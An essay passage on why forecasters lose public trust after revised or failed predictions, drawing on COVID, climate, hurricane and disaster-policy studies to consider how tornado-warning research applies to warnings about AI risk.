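Forecasters may also lose trust when they revise a figure, as Neil Ferguson did in March 2020. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on how more than 6,000 Americans reacted to uncertain and changing COVID-19 projections. In these experiments, playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support for using it at first, but if the projection later changed, that added support could disappear and trust in science could even fall.

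This is a reason for forecasters not to sound more certain than they are, but it doesn't show whether people are more forgiving when a figure changes because they responded to it. Researchers could test this by telling some people only that a projection had fallen and others that it had fallen because of new controls.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970 and found that the predicted dates for 48 of them (61%) had already passed. Rode argued that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts that fail, and that repeated failures can undermine trust in the science behind them.

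They counted predictions and inferred the loss of trust without measuring it. A date in a warning can mean the day a disaster will happen or the last chance to prevent it. In 1989 the Associated Press reported a warning from Noel Brown, a United Nations environment official, that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend wasn't reversed by 2000. His deadline was for reversing the trend, but when 2000 came and the nations were still above water, the warning may have looked false to anyone who remembered only the date.

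A warning that sets a final deadline for action is also hard to check, because missing the deadline has no immediately visible effect. Anyone who gives such a warning therefore needs to say in advance what they expect to observe soon after the deadline.

### Why prevention earns little credit

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster that almost happened. In *Why near-miss events can decrease an individual's protective response to hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants who were told that luck had kept earlier storms from doing damage were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who heard nothing about past storms. This held for both the general public and people with a special interest in disasters. In a second study, people who knew of a near miss were less willing to evacuate, even when the researchers told them the probability of damage.

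These people treated good luck as evidence that they were safe. When people prevent a disaster, the house is undamaged because of their work rather than luck, but it looks the same afterward. If people misjudge luck even when told it was luck, they may well overlook the work of an engineer they have never heard of.

How someone describes the near miss can change this. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people become complacent when they think of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when they think of it as a disaster that almost did. If there is evidence of how close the danger came, a warner who wants credit for prevention could therefore show it, as the ozone researchers could with the hole over Antarctica.

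Politicians have little to gain from preventing disasters, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the study estimated that each $1 of that spending prevents about $15 of future damage.

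It isn't clear whether voters undervalue preparation or never hear about it. Someone who receives a relief cheque knows the government sent it, but hardly anyone knows who paid for a flood wall. If voters mainly lack information, a politician could earn some credit by publicising the wall and the water level it held back. If they hear about it and still don't care, a warner who asks a minister to act is also asking the minister to give up votes.

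### From tornadoes to a single catastrophe

A person in Alabama may hear dozens of tornado warnings from the same weather service and can see each time whether a tornado arrived. Warnings about AI come from many people with different reputations, and nobody has experienced the event they describe, so listeners can't learn from experience how often such warnings are right. One person's careless warning may also reduce trust in another person's careful one. Tornado studies can't measure this effect because they involve a single source.

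Tornado and AI warnings also differ in how much people could lose by responding. A family that shelters for half an hour without need loses very little, so it may easily forgive a false alarm. Halting AI development for years could deprive people of jobs, medicines and a great deal of money. The tornado results may therefore underestimate how much trust people would lose after a needless response, though they may be more accurate for warnings that lead to no action.

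People also need a way to recognise a false alarm. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, but many warnings about AI have no date, so they never visibly fail. Evan Hubinger's warning has a time limit, "within the next decade". If his estimate of a little over 10% is right, there is an almost 90% chance that humanity will still be alive in 2036. In that case, his warning will almost certainly look like a false alarm.

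The findings about efficacy and fear probably transfer better, because they concern how people react to a message before anyone knows the outcome. They don't depend on the danger having happened before. But a treaty requires more of people than a vaccination does, and we shouldn't expect the effects to be the same size.

It is hard to tell whether people are already tired of warnings about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues wrote that this concern was holding steady at around 60%, and cited the foundation's polling among their evidence. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that the warnings caused it. To find out, researchers would have to survey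 the same people before and after a well-known deadline passes. They could use Jacob Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which leaves them until 2030 to prepare.
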